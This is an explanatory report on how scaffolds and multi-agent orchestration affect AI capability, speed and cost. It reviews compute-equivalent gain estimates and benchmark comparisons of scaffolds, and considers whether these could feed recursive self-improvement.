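# Can multi-agent orchestration and scaffolding drive rapid AI self-improvement?

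## What scaffolding and orchestration are, and how they might speed up AI progress

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developer trains it by running a long computation over a huge body of data, which sets the model's billions of internal numbers. Those numbers then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, but the results people get from it can still vary a good deal with the software around it and the number of copies running at once. That software, called a scaffold (or "harness" or "wrapper"), gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and controls what happens to each output. Orchestration means dividing work among several running copies of a model, passing information between them and combining their results. Most AI research is done on computers, so better scaffolds and bigger teams of agents might speed up the development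 of better AI, and some researchers think each improvement could help produce the next.

### One coding task, three arrangements

An online shop's checkout page might charge the wrong amount when a customer pays in euros with a discount code. The simplest way to use a model to fix this is a single call, with one input and one output. A programmer pastes the suspect code and a description of the problem into a chat window, and the model returns a revised version. The model has no access to the rest of the program and cannot run its correction. If the fault is in another file, the revised code may look sensible but fix nothing, and the programmer has to discover that.

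A scaffold turns the same model into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools. An agent in this sense is a model together with a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. The scaffold sends the model the complaint and a list of commands it may request: search the files, open one, edit it, run the tests. The model now outputs a request, such as a search for every place where the program applies a discount. The scaffold runs the search, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again. A later output edits a file, and another runs the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text and the model tries again. The loop stops when the model outputs a message that the task is finished, or when the scaffold hits a limit on steps or spending. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known commercial scaffolds for programming. According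 to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), they break a large project into a series of tasks, each small enough for a model to handle.

Everything the agent has read and done has to fit into its context window, the text a model can take in at once, and a long job fills it. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* calls the window "a hard ceiling" on what one agent can do, and adds that a lone agent doesn't specialise and has no other agents to coordinate with.

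Suppose the shop now wants to sell in twelve currencies. A lead agent can look through the program, write a plan and start one subagent to change the database, another to rebuild the checkout page and a third to write tests. Each subagent runs its own loop in a fresh context window and returns a short report instead of everything it read. The lead agent compares the reports, sends back whatever does not fit and merges the rest. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system that creates subagents on demand, represents every agent as a combination of an instruction, a context, tools and a model. The shop's three subagents may all run on the same model and still do quite different work, because the lead agent gives them different instructions, context and tools.

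A team of agents also has problems that a single agent does not. The checkout subagent needs the name that the database subagent gave the new currency field, and two subagents may edit the same file at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an essay from a research institute that studies trends in AI, mentions two workarounds, giving each agent its own working copy of the code or giving each its own files. Some systems avoid the problem altogether. In xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, several instances attempt the same task. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a tool for questions that need many sources, the subagents look into different parts of a question and change nothing that the others rely on.

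A swarm applies the same idea at a larger scale, with many agents, usually copies of one model, working on one goal at the same time. OpenAI did much to popularize the term in September 2026, when it announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

### Capability, speed and cost

All these arrangements use inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model rather than to train it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that reasoning models score better the longer they work on an answer, but that people don't want to wait three years for one. Several agents can shorten the wait by running the computation in parallel. Brown added that this is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context.

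A scaffold or a team can therefore change the hardest task a system can complete, the time it takes, or the price, though not necessarily all in the same direction. Epoch AI collected figures on all three for Claude Research. The team of agents outscored a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation, and running tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the team used 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as a single agent, and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

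These numbers measure different things. The time saving is a best case on complex queries, and it could hold even if the answers were no better. The score doesn't measure speed, and because the team had nearly four times the single agent's budget, it doesn't show how a single agent would have done with equal spending. Epoch AI attributes many of the improvements to the additional tokens, but argues that one agent could not have used them well within one context window. If so, using a team contributed something beyond the extra spending.

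Brown gave a clearer example in the same conversation, which 林 (2026) condensed into Chinese in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*. On some benchmarks, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 finish in half the time that one copy needs. Four agents working half as long use twice the computation, so the customer pays double for the faster answer. This doesn't show whether four agents can solve a problem that one cannot. Product descriptions tend to blur this distinction. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* combined claims about capability and speed when it introduced the feature, saying that it "goes beyond the capabilities of a single agent" by using subagents to "accelerate complex work". Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, insists on separating the two because, on his reading of the data, extra agents help much more with speed than with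 solving harder problems.

Time limits can make a gain in speed look like a gain in capability. If a test allows two hours, a team that needs one hour passes and a lone agent that needs three hours fails, even though the lone agent would pass a longer test. Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed something like this, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In those tests, 100 agents were far ahead after two hours, but smaller teams caught up when they had longer. A team can also be more capable than a lone agent. A lone agent may misread the shop's discount rules at the start and build on the mistake for as long as it runs. If a second agent catches the error, the team completes a task that the lone agent would not have completed with more time, which is a gain in capability regardless of the cost.

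Scaffolding can also change cost without changing speed or capability. A scaffold that hands routine steps to a smaller model may do the same job in the same time for less money. The savings matter to anyone who wants to run thousands of agents, but they are not evidence that the agents can do anything new.

### From scripted roles to trained coordination

Someone or something has to decide that the currency job needs three subagents and what each should do. In 2025, an engineer often made that decision beforehand and wrote it into the scaffold. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's prompts for Claude Research specified roles such as a "search subagent" and a "citations subagent" and how many agents to start.

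In the August 2025 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain expected such scripts to fade. As a precedent, they noted that GPT-4 users used to add "let's think step by step" to their questions, until later training made the phrase unnecessary. They also expected laboratories to spend some of their growing computing budgets on training copies of a model together, so that the model would learn by trial and error not to start 50 agents on a simple job. I think their better argument is the one that doesn't depend on history repeating itself. An engineer writing a prompt cannot foresee every task, but an agent that has just read the shop's code has the facts it needs to divide the work.

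They limited the forecast to the next year or two. They left open how many tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but guessed that most economically relevant ones can.

According to Understanding AI, Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that OpenAI now trains some models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to work alone, and incoming messages disrupted their reasoning.

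*OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026) translates the part of the Patel interview in which Brown describes the problems with the lead-agent design. Two subagents with similar tasks usually cannot communicate, even when one already has the information the other is looking for. A subagent given an unclear instruction can either return a question instead of a result or guess what the instruction meant. Engineers can add channels for such cases, but each one makes the scaffold more complicated. OpenAI instead built in as little structure as it could. An agent can send a message at any time with a single tool call, and the message goes directly into the recipient's context. Brown recalled two agents that had reached different answers. They went through each other's reasoning until one accepted the other's result and told the rest of the group that it had changed its answer.

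Layers of command, including something like middle managers, also appeared without anyone specifying them. However, in 林's version of the interview, Brown says that OpenAI supplied some starting assumptions about sensible communication, and that the models had already learned a lot about organisations from human writing. Brown also works for the company that sells these systems. He attributes the success mainly to more general and more powerful models and does not say what else changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the joint training contributed.

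Users can see some of the change. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, had expected people to design teams of agents much as they design companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm*, a post on One Useful Thing, he writes that he was wrong. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra in its "ultra" mode, started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm a topic for his next post, and thirteen agents when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

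The scaffold still has to deliver messages, run commands and cap spending. But models now learn in training some of what engineers used to write into the scaffold, which makes it harder to tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The same bare messaging tool might do very little for a model without that training.

### Four routes to faster AI progress

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* traces the idea that AI might speed up its own development to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI, which speeds up the research further. An intelligence explosion is a version of this loop strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating for a time. Even with the loop, progress may slow down if each improvement is harder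 to find than the last. Economists' growth models describe these opposing effects with equations.

Scaffolds and teams of agents could contribute to AI self-improvement in four ways. Most directly, a better scaffold raises capability at once. Training a frontier model takes months, while an engineer can change a scaffold in an afternoon and try it on an existing model. If the change lets the model finish tasks it used to fail, capability has gone up without a training run. Some researchers express this kind of gain as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

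Many agents could also do AI research in parallel. Running experiments doesn't make the agents themselves smarter, as Understanding AI points out, but the next model might be smarter and might arrive sooner. Faster research alone can be enough for this, provided that each agent can do useful work and someone can pay for the computation. According to 80,000 Hours, if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of these engineers, while probably fewer than 10,000 people now work on frontier AI.

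A scaffold is a program, and language models can write programs, so an agent can edit its own scaffold. It can test the new version on a set of tasks and keep the edit if the score rises. The improved agent then attempts the next edit. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, and the model's weights don't change.

Finally, a group of agents might manage what none of its members could alone. Brown compared the AI systems of 2025 to "cavemen", meaning, according to Understanding AI, that they were isolated and had nothing like cooperation or civilisation. Humans owe much of what they can do to other people's discoveries, and agents that build on one another's work might likewise get further than any single copy, however long it ran. 80,000 Hours imagines a firm in which every worker is a copy of whoever is best at the job, and whatever one copy learns passes to the others. This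 route requires a gain in capability. A swarm that only finishes sooner what one agent would have finished anyway helps AI research through the parallel route instead.

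## Expressing the gain from scaffolding as extra training compute

If one scaffold adds ten points to a model's score on a coding test and another adds ten points on a mathematics test, the two gains may not be equally impressive, because ten points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on the other. To compare such gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) converts them into training compute. This is a natural unit because models tend to improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a scaffold is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the scaffold.

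### How the conversion works

Let P(C) be the score a model reaches without a scaffold when its developer trains it as efficiently as possible with compute C. Suppose a model trained with compute C₀ scores s with a scaffold, and let C* be the training compute a model would need to score s without one, so that P(C*) = s. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio C*/C₀.

In an invented example, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 points on a test. A model scores 40 without a scaffold and 52 with one. The 12-point gain equals 12/8 = 1.5 tenfold increases, so the CEG is 10^1.5, or about 32. Without the scaffold, the developer would need about 32 times as much training compute to reach 52.

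The slope is in an exponent, so small errors in it change the CEG a lot. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 7 points, a scaffold that adds 12 points has a CEG of 52. If the increase adds 9 points, the CEG is 22. On a test where it adds only 2 points, the same 12-point gain gives a CEG of a million. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG can mean that a scaffold is very good or that extra training hardly helps on that test.

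The CEG can also change with the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less training compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. This is a change in how developers train a model, not a scaffold, but if a scaffold helped large models more than small ones, a CEG measured on a small model would not apply to a large one.

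### Estimates from the models of 2023

Davidson and colleagues estimated CEGs from other people's papers and ran no experiments themselves. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had taken 20 times as much compute to train, the CEG was at least 20. Where they found no such pair, they fitted a line to the scores of models of different sizes and read C* off it. When a paper had several valid pairs on one benchmark, they usually kept the pair with the highest CEG, which pushes the estimates up.

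The paper sorts the enhancements into five kinds. It uses "scaffolding" only for programs that structure a model's reasoning or pass information between copies of it. In the wider sense, a scaffold also includes three other kinds: tools, prompts and methods for choosing among several answers. The fifth kind, better data for further training, changes the model itself.

| Kind | Example | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
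|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; 1 (no gain) on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
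| Solution choice | A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Minerva, a model trained further on cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on two hard tests; about 5 on two easier ones | About 10% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. Epoch AI, where one of the paper's authors worked, put the typical gain at between 5 and 30. The costs cover computation but not the researchers' time. All of these figures come from models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, so they show only how much enhancements improved models from 2020 to 2023.

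The evidence on scaffolding in the narrow sense was limited. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible lines of reasoning, or for Parsel, which breaks a programming problem into functions and tests combinations of them. Parsel solved 25.5% of a set of programming problems on which earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%, but the published results were not enough to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

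The remaining method, LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), has a model try several actions, run the code it writes, reflect on what failed and continue from the most promising attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt. OpenAI had not published either model's training compute, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the CEG was over 10.

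The second LATS estimate, on questions that need facts from several documents, was equivalent to about 400 times more training compute. One paper found a 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this test, and another found that LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, a simpler scaffold. Treating 15 points as one tenfold increase in compute gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. On the same compute estimates, a model without LATS would have needed 40 times GPT-4's training compute to match this score. Davidson and colleagues call the figure very uncertain, since the line relating score to compute rests on two data points, and I would give it no weight.

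Even the more careful figure of 10 depends on which published scores are used. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, lists four reported HumanEval scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold (67%, 80%, 82% and 87%) and a score of 86.9% for GPT-3.5 with LATS. When *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reran GPT-3.5 with LATS five times, it averaged 80.4%, which is lower than two of the four GPT-4 scores. If either of those two is the right comparison, the smaller model did not outscore GPT-4, and the comparison gives no lower bound.

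The estimates for chain of thought shrank when Davidson and colleagues checked them against a second family of models. The original figure of over 9 came from PaLM, whose largest version had received too little training for its size, so increasing the model's size helped less than it should have. With newer models and tests that were mostly less mathematical, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, without chain-of-thought prompting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation produced a meaningless 0.05.

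METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran a more direct test. It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity and tried them on 195 tasks, from fixing servers to answering science questions. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the success rate of METR's simplest agent by 26 percentage points, to about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

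The 26-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. If that replacement was worth ten times the training compute, the 8 points from METR's scaffold work were worth about 10^(8/26), or a factor of two. This comparison is crude, and its baseline agent could already run commands, so it measures the step from a simple scaffold to an elaborate one. That step is the one that matters for future gains, since agents now come with basic tools. METR also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its simplest one with the same model, which would be a CEG below 1.

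### Adding the gains together

If each enhancement is worth a factor of 10 or 20, several together might be worth thousands. For SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the combined gain, and they published their work on the Alignment Forum. They wanted to know how much more capable a released or stolen model could become over the years as people improved the tools and software around it.

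Enhancements overlap, so multiplying their CEGs would overstate the total. Lifland and colleagues therefore gave each one a "composability" exponent between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 means the gains multiply in full, and 0 means the smaller gain adds nothing. For instance, they estimated a combined CEG of 7 for the scaffolds before LATS, a CEG of 20 for LATS alone, and a composability of 0.4, which gives 7^0.4 × 20, or about 44. The combined CEG for each of the five kinds of enhancement was 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding, 161 for solution choice and 169 for data.

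To combine these, they ranked the totals from highest to lowest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before. With a constant M of 0.6, the exponents are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.13:

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

Simply multiplying the factors would have given more than 800 million. Scaffolding ranks fourth, so its 44 contributes a factor of only about 2.3 to the result. The choice of M is a judgement. Lifland and colleagues considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and the total runs from about 1,200 to about 2.4 million across that range.

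Their central estimate rises by a factor of ten a year, or by between 4 and 40 for the other values of M. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If the tenfold figure were right, improvements to a finished model would have added more each year than the growth in training compute.

Lifland and colleagues rightly ask readers not to take the number too seriously. They adjusted each CEG by hand to fit an "average task" that they admit is ill-defined. They meant to include only enhancements that multiply inference compute by at most 100, but their table lists LATS at about 160 and the verifier at 200. They also did not hold spending constant over time, so part of the trend reflects people paying for more computation. They thought the enhancements they had missed might roughly cancel this out.

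There was little evidence on how gains combine. In one pair of results, LATS and ReAct together gave a CEG of about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 expected from multiplying their separate gains, though both numbers depend on the same two-point line as the 400. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled tests, but on changes to training instead of scaffolds. The combined gain was 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

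Lifland and colleagues also expect a limit to how much enhancements can improve a given model. They think it is practically impossible for any enhancement to make the 2019 model GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If a fixed model has such a limit, improving its scaffold can produce a burst of progress, but that progress can't continue without a better model.

A LessWrong commenter on *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* thought such quick improvements created good conditions for recursive self-improvement, but added that the existing methods levelled off at a reasonably safe point. A CEG cannot show whether this will continue, because it measures the size of a gain and not how easily that gain leads to the next one.

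### Separating software from spending and special access

By 2026 the line between a model and its enhancements had moved. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither initial training nor standard further training. They distinguish three:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation while the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
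- Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and teams of agents. Their main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. They also count fine-tuning for a narrow use here, although it changes the model.
- Asset gain comes from things that the developer did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

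Goemans and colleagues define these gains in words, without equations, although they say that they formalise them. They acknowledge that real systems combine the gains. An agent that looks for security flaws needs software to test its ideas (systems gain) and a large budget to test many of them (inference gain). An experimenter could separate the two by giving a simple scaffold the same budget as the elaborate one. Any remaining difference in performance would be systems gain.

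Goemans and colleagues expect gains from inference compute to be easier to predict than gains from new scaffolds, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between inference compute and performance. Past scaffold designs give little indication of how good the next will be. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a smooth line through Lifland and colleagues' totals.

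For asset gain, Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues as showing that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The figure seems to come from Minerva, for which a fitted line gave a CEG of 1,700 on a hard mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues wrote that some estimates from that method seemed "implausibly high", and their direct comparison of models supports only a CEG above 67. The gain also came from data rather than a scaffold.

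Goemans and colleagues also answer the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. They accept that many of the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier, but reply that scaffolding makes cheaper and weaker models more capable, so more people can do dangerous things even if the best systems get no better. That is a fair answer for governance, but the speed of AI progress depends on the best systems. Goemans and colleagues suggest that complex scaffolds may help those systems more as models improve, though they support this with examples rather than measurements.

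### When extra computation looks like a better design

A CEG measures only training compute and leaves out the compute needed to run the system. AlphaCode, an early programming system, shows how misleading this can be. A small version that generated a million candidate solutions per problem beat a version that was trained with 100 times as much compute but generated only a thousand. Davidson and colleagues therefore credit the extra sampling with a CEG of over 100, although the only change to the small model was that it made a thousand times as many attempts.

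They dealt with the problem by listing the running cost beside each CEG. They estimated that LATS's running cost was 80 times the original. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was about 168 times, which the LATS team confirmed.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much inference compute can replace training compute. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten required roughly 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The example behind this estimate points to a somewhat better rate. To reach the same score on a set of hard science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 that the others needed. At either rate, an 80-fold increase in inference compute would replace at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The rate comes from later models,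 many of them trained to use long reasoning, so it may overstate how much the models that LATS used would gain from extra inference. Still, a CEG of over 10 with 80 times the inference compute doesn't prove that the search procedure itself was good.

*AI Agents That Matter* made the comparison in dollars. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 80.4% of the HumanEval problems for $9.49, and GPT-4 with LATS solved 88.0% for $134.50. A simple baseline called "warming" solved 93.2% with GPT-4 for $2.45. With GPT-4, the elaborate LATS search cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems.

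Lifland and colleagues reply that a method which turns extra computation into better results is valuable even when the computation explains much of the gain. Perhaps nobody used more computation with the older methods because it wouldn't have helped. Ruiloba Portilla's data support part of this, since performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period. A scaffold that lets performance keep improving past that point improves the system. But to show that a scaffold does this, researchers have to compare it with other methods at several compute budgets, and a single CEG doesn't include that comparison.

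### When there is no model to compare with

The calculation fails if no amount of training would let a model without the scaffold reach the score. A model that can only produce text cannot book a flight or repair a server, so P never reaches s and C* doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many scaffolds for this reason. They suggested comparing one agent with another instead, but in 2023 they found little data for it.

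Overestimating a scaffold's gain has become a bigger problem since 2023. Goemans and colleagues note that standard tools and prompting methods are now ubiquitous, and developers train models to use them. Removing the tools from such a model makes it work under conditions it was not trained for, unlike the plain models of 2023, so the scaffold's gain will look larger than it is. If the comparison instead starts from a simple standard scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on which scaffold the researchers call standard.

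Training may not be able to replace every scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a "student" model could learn to match a "teacher" that used a scaffold, without using one itself. Students the same size as their teachers did not catch up. The gap narrowed or closed when students were larger or reasoned for longer, or when the scaffold was simpler. The paper also shows that, under a standard but unproven assumption in the theory of computation, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot. For such problems no CEG exists, even in principle, unless the model may reason for longer, in which case the comparison must include inference compute again.

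Training compute, the horizontal axis, has also become harder to measure. The LATS estimate already relied on guesses about the training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Apollo Research, which forecasts the performance of the best agents, cites missing compute figures as a limitation of earlier methods and has tried methods that use a model's release date. A scaffold's gain could then be expressed in months of progress. This avoids guessing at compute, but a month of progress represents a larger improvement in some years than in others.

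Lifland and colleagues concluded that the CEG "has serious flaws" and is most useful for small changes. They recommended that later work mostly track performance itself, with the model held fixed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) does this by comparing GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy with different scaffolds on 3,900 test items. The model did clearly better with the best scaffold than with none. Scaffolds it wrote for itself helped somewhat, but the large gains came from scaffolds written by stronger models. Those scaffolds draw on abilities that the stronger models acquired through their own, more expensive training, but a CEG would count the gains as coming from software.

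## The same model under different scaffolds

A more direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to keep the model fixed, change the scaffold, and compare the scores and costs. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons across 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of agents' test scores and the cost of each run. The tests covered programming, web browsing, scientific work and research questions.

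HAL typically runs a model on each test with two scaffolds. One is a generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action, such as searching the web, by writing and running Python code. The other is a specialist scaffold built for that test, although many of the specialist scaffolds are fairly general in design.

### A hundred times cheaper, in the best case

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a percentage point gained near that limit often represents more progress than one gained near 50%. Gundlach and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 94% to 95% raises it by 0.19. They plotted the logit against the cost of each run and drew a line for each scaffold through its best results at each cost.

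On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published papers, switching from the generalist to a specialist scaffold could cut the price by a factor of about 100 at the same accuracy. The team had estimated in earlier work that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate this saving with roughly two years of progress.

This is their strongest case, but part of the saving may come from a change of model. Each line runs through the models that did best with that scaffold, so the comparison can be between a cheap model in the specialist scaffold and an expensive one in the generalist scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the source of the data, compared the same models in both kinds of scaffold on three tests. The specialist scaffolds were more accurate, but the generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons.

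A scaffold that raises the cost of each run can still save money if it lets a cheaper model replace a more expensive one. The manager scaffold in *GVS5H* (2026) plans a programming task and then runs up to ten rounds of work on it, which costs roughly three times as much as a single call. GPT-5.6-Luna with the manager was as accurate as the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra without it, at less than half the price.

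To compare the influence of scaffolds and models, Gundlach and colleagues started from a simple equation:

logit(accuracy) = benchmark + b × log(cost) + error

The benchmark term accounts for some tests being harder than others. Together with cost, it explained about half of the variation in the results (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model instead. Adding both sets of terms, in either order, gave similar results.

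However, the equation favours scaffolds in two ways. Most specialist scaffolds appear on only one test, so each gets a term fitted to that test alone. Each model gets one term for all its tests, so a model that is good at programming but bad at browsing will look average. Better models also tend to cost more, so the cost term has probably absorbed some of the difference between models. The result concerns performance for a given sum of money, and doesn't mean that changing the scaffold usually raises accuracy more than changing the model.

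### Scaffolds that help one model and hurt another

On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific work, the specialist scaffold, which has the model debug its own code, made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, the specialist scaffold was Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. It made some models more accurate and cheaper to run, but others less accurate, more expensive or both.

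The ranking of the models on GAIA also changed a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. It was 0.17, so a pair had only about a 58% chance of keeping its order. Across all the tests, uneven effects like those on GAIA were about as common as uniform ones. Gundlach and colleagues contrast these uneven effects with improvements such as FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of a Transformer's main calculations, which helps essentially every model. They don't know why scaffolds differ in this way, but suggest that some may work better on small budgets and others on large ones.

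A single multiplier hides how much a scaffold's benefit varies between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects HAL's results for SWE-agent, a scaffold for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in the generalist scaffold and 68% in SWE-agent, while GPT-5 at its medium setting went from 12% to 46%. Both models gained 34 points, but the odds of success rose about fourfold for Claude and sixfold for GPT-5. A third model, o4-mini, gained nearly 48 points. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from one of these models could be badly wrong for the other two. Forecasting AI progress is harder still, because it requires estimating the gain for models that don't exist yet.

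A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while succeeding on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached 82.1% on CORE-Bench in two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 papers. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on a set of software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the other four solved another 37 between them, for a total of 184. All five solved only 52. *ReCreate* treats the 37 as room for improvement, but this probably overstates the benefit of changing scaffolds, since running the same scaffold twice would also solve somewhat different problems. To solve all 184, a system would also have to recognise which of the five answers was right.

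### When the baseline is another good scaffold

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the generalist scaffold they used as a baseline. Many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialist scaffolds may also fit their own tests too closely to be much use elsewhere, and the data include only a handful of generalists, including Claude Code. The team could not separate the effects of memory, tools and prompts within a scaffold. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis under their guidance, and they call the study a first pass.

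Accuracy can differ much less between general-purpose scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gave the model only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, added tools for reading, searching and editing files and had no such time limit. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. The one clear exception was the model Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. The choice of model would have explained more if the models had differed more in ability, but the scaffold's share is strikingly small given that one scaffold offered only a single tool.

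Gaps between scaffolds were larger in older leaderboard entries. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 between the best and worst model in the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. But different teams submitted these entries and put different amounts of work into them. When teams later resubmitted the same scaffold and model, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. The effect in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* could therefore be smaller because the models are newer, the scaffolds are closer in quality, or the experiment was controlled.

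Token use varies much more than accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates for a given model differed by at most 8 points. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports, as its most extreme case, a Codex run that used 2.4 million tokens, 139 times as many as the same model used for the same task in another set-up.

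A more specialised scaffold can use more tokens than a general-purpose one. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested agents on writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Specialised agents used an average of 4.99 million tokens for each success, while Claude Code used between 1.45 and 3.33 million, partly because the specialised agents kept trying to speed up a kernel after they had a correct one. That extra work may be worthwhile if the kernel then runs in every training job.

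### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

The lower score came from the standard scaffold that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses for every company's models. That scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from a scaffold called the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It handles long conversations with compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

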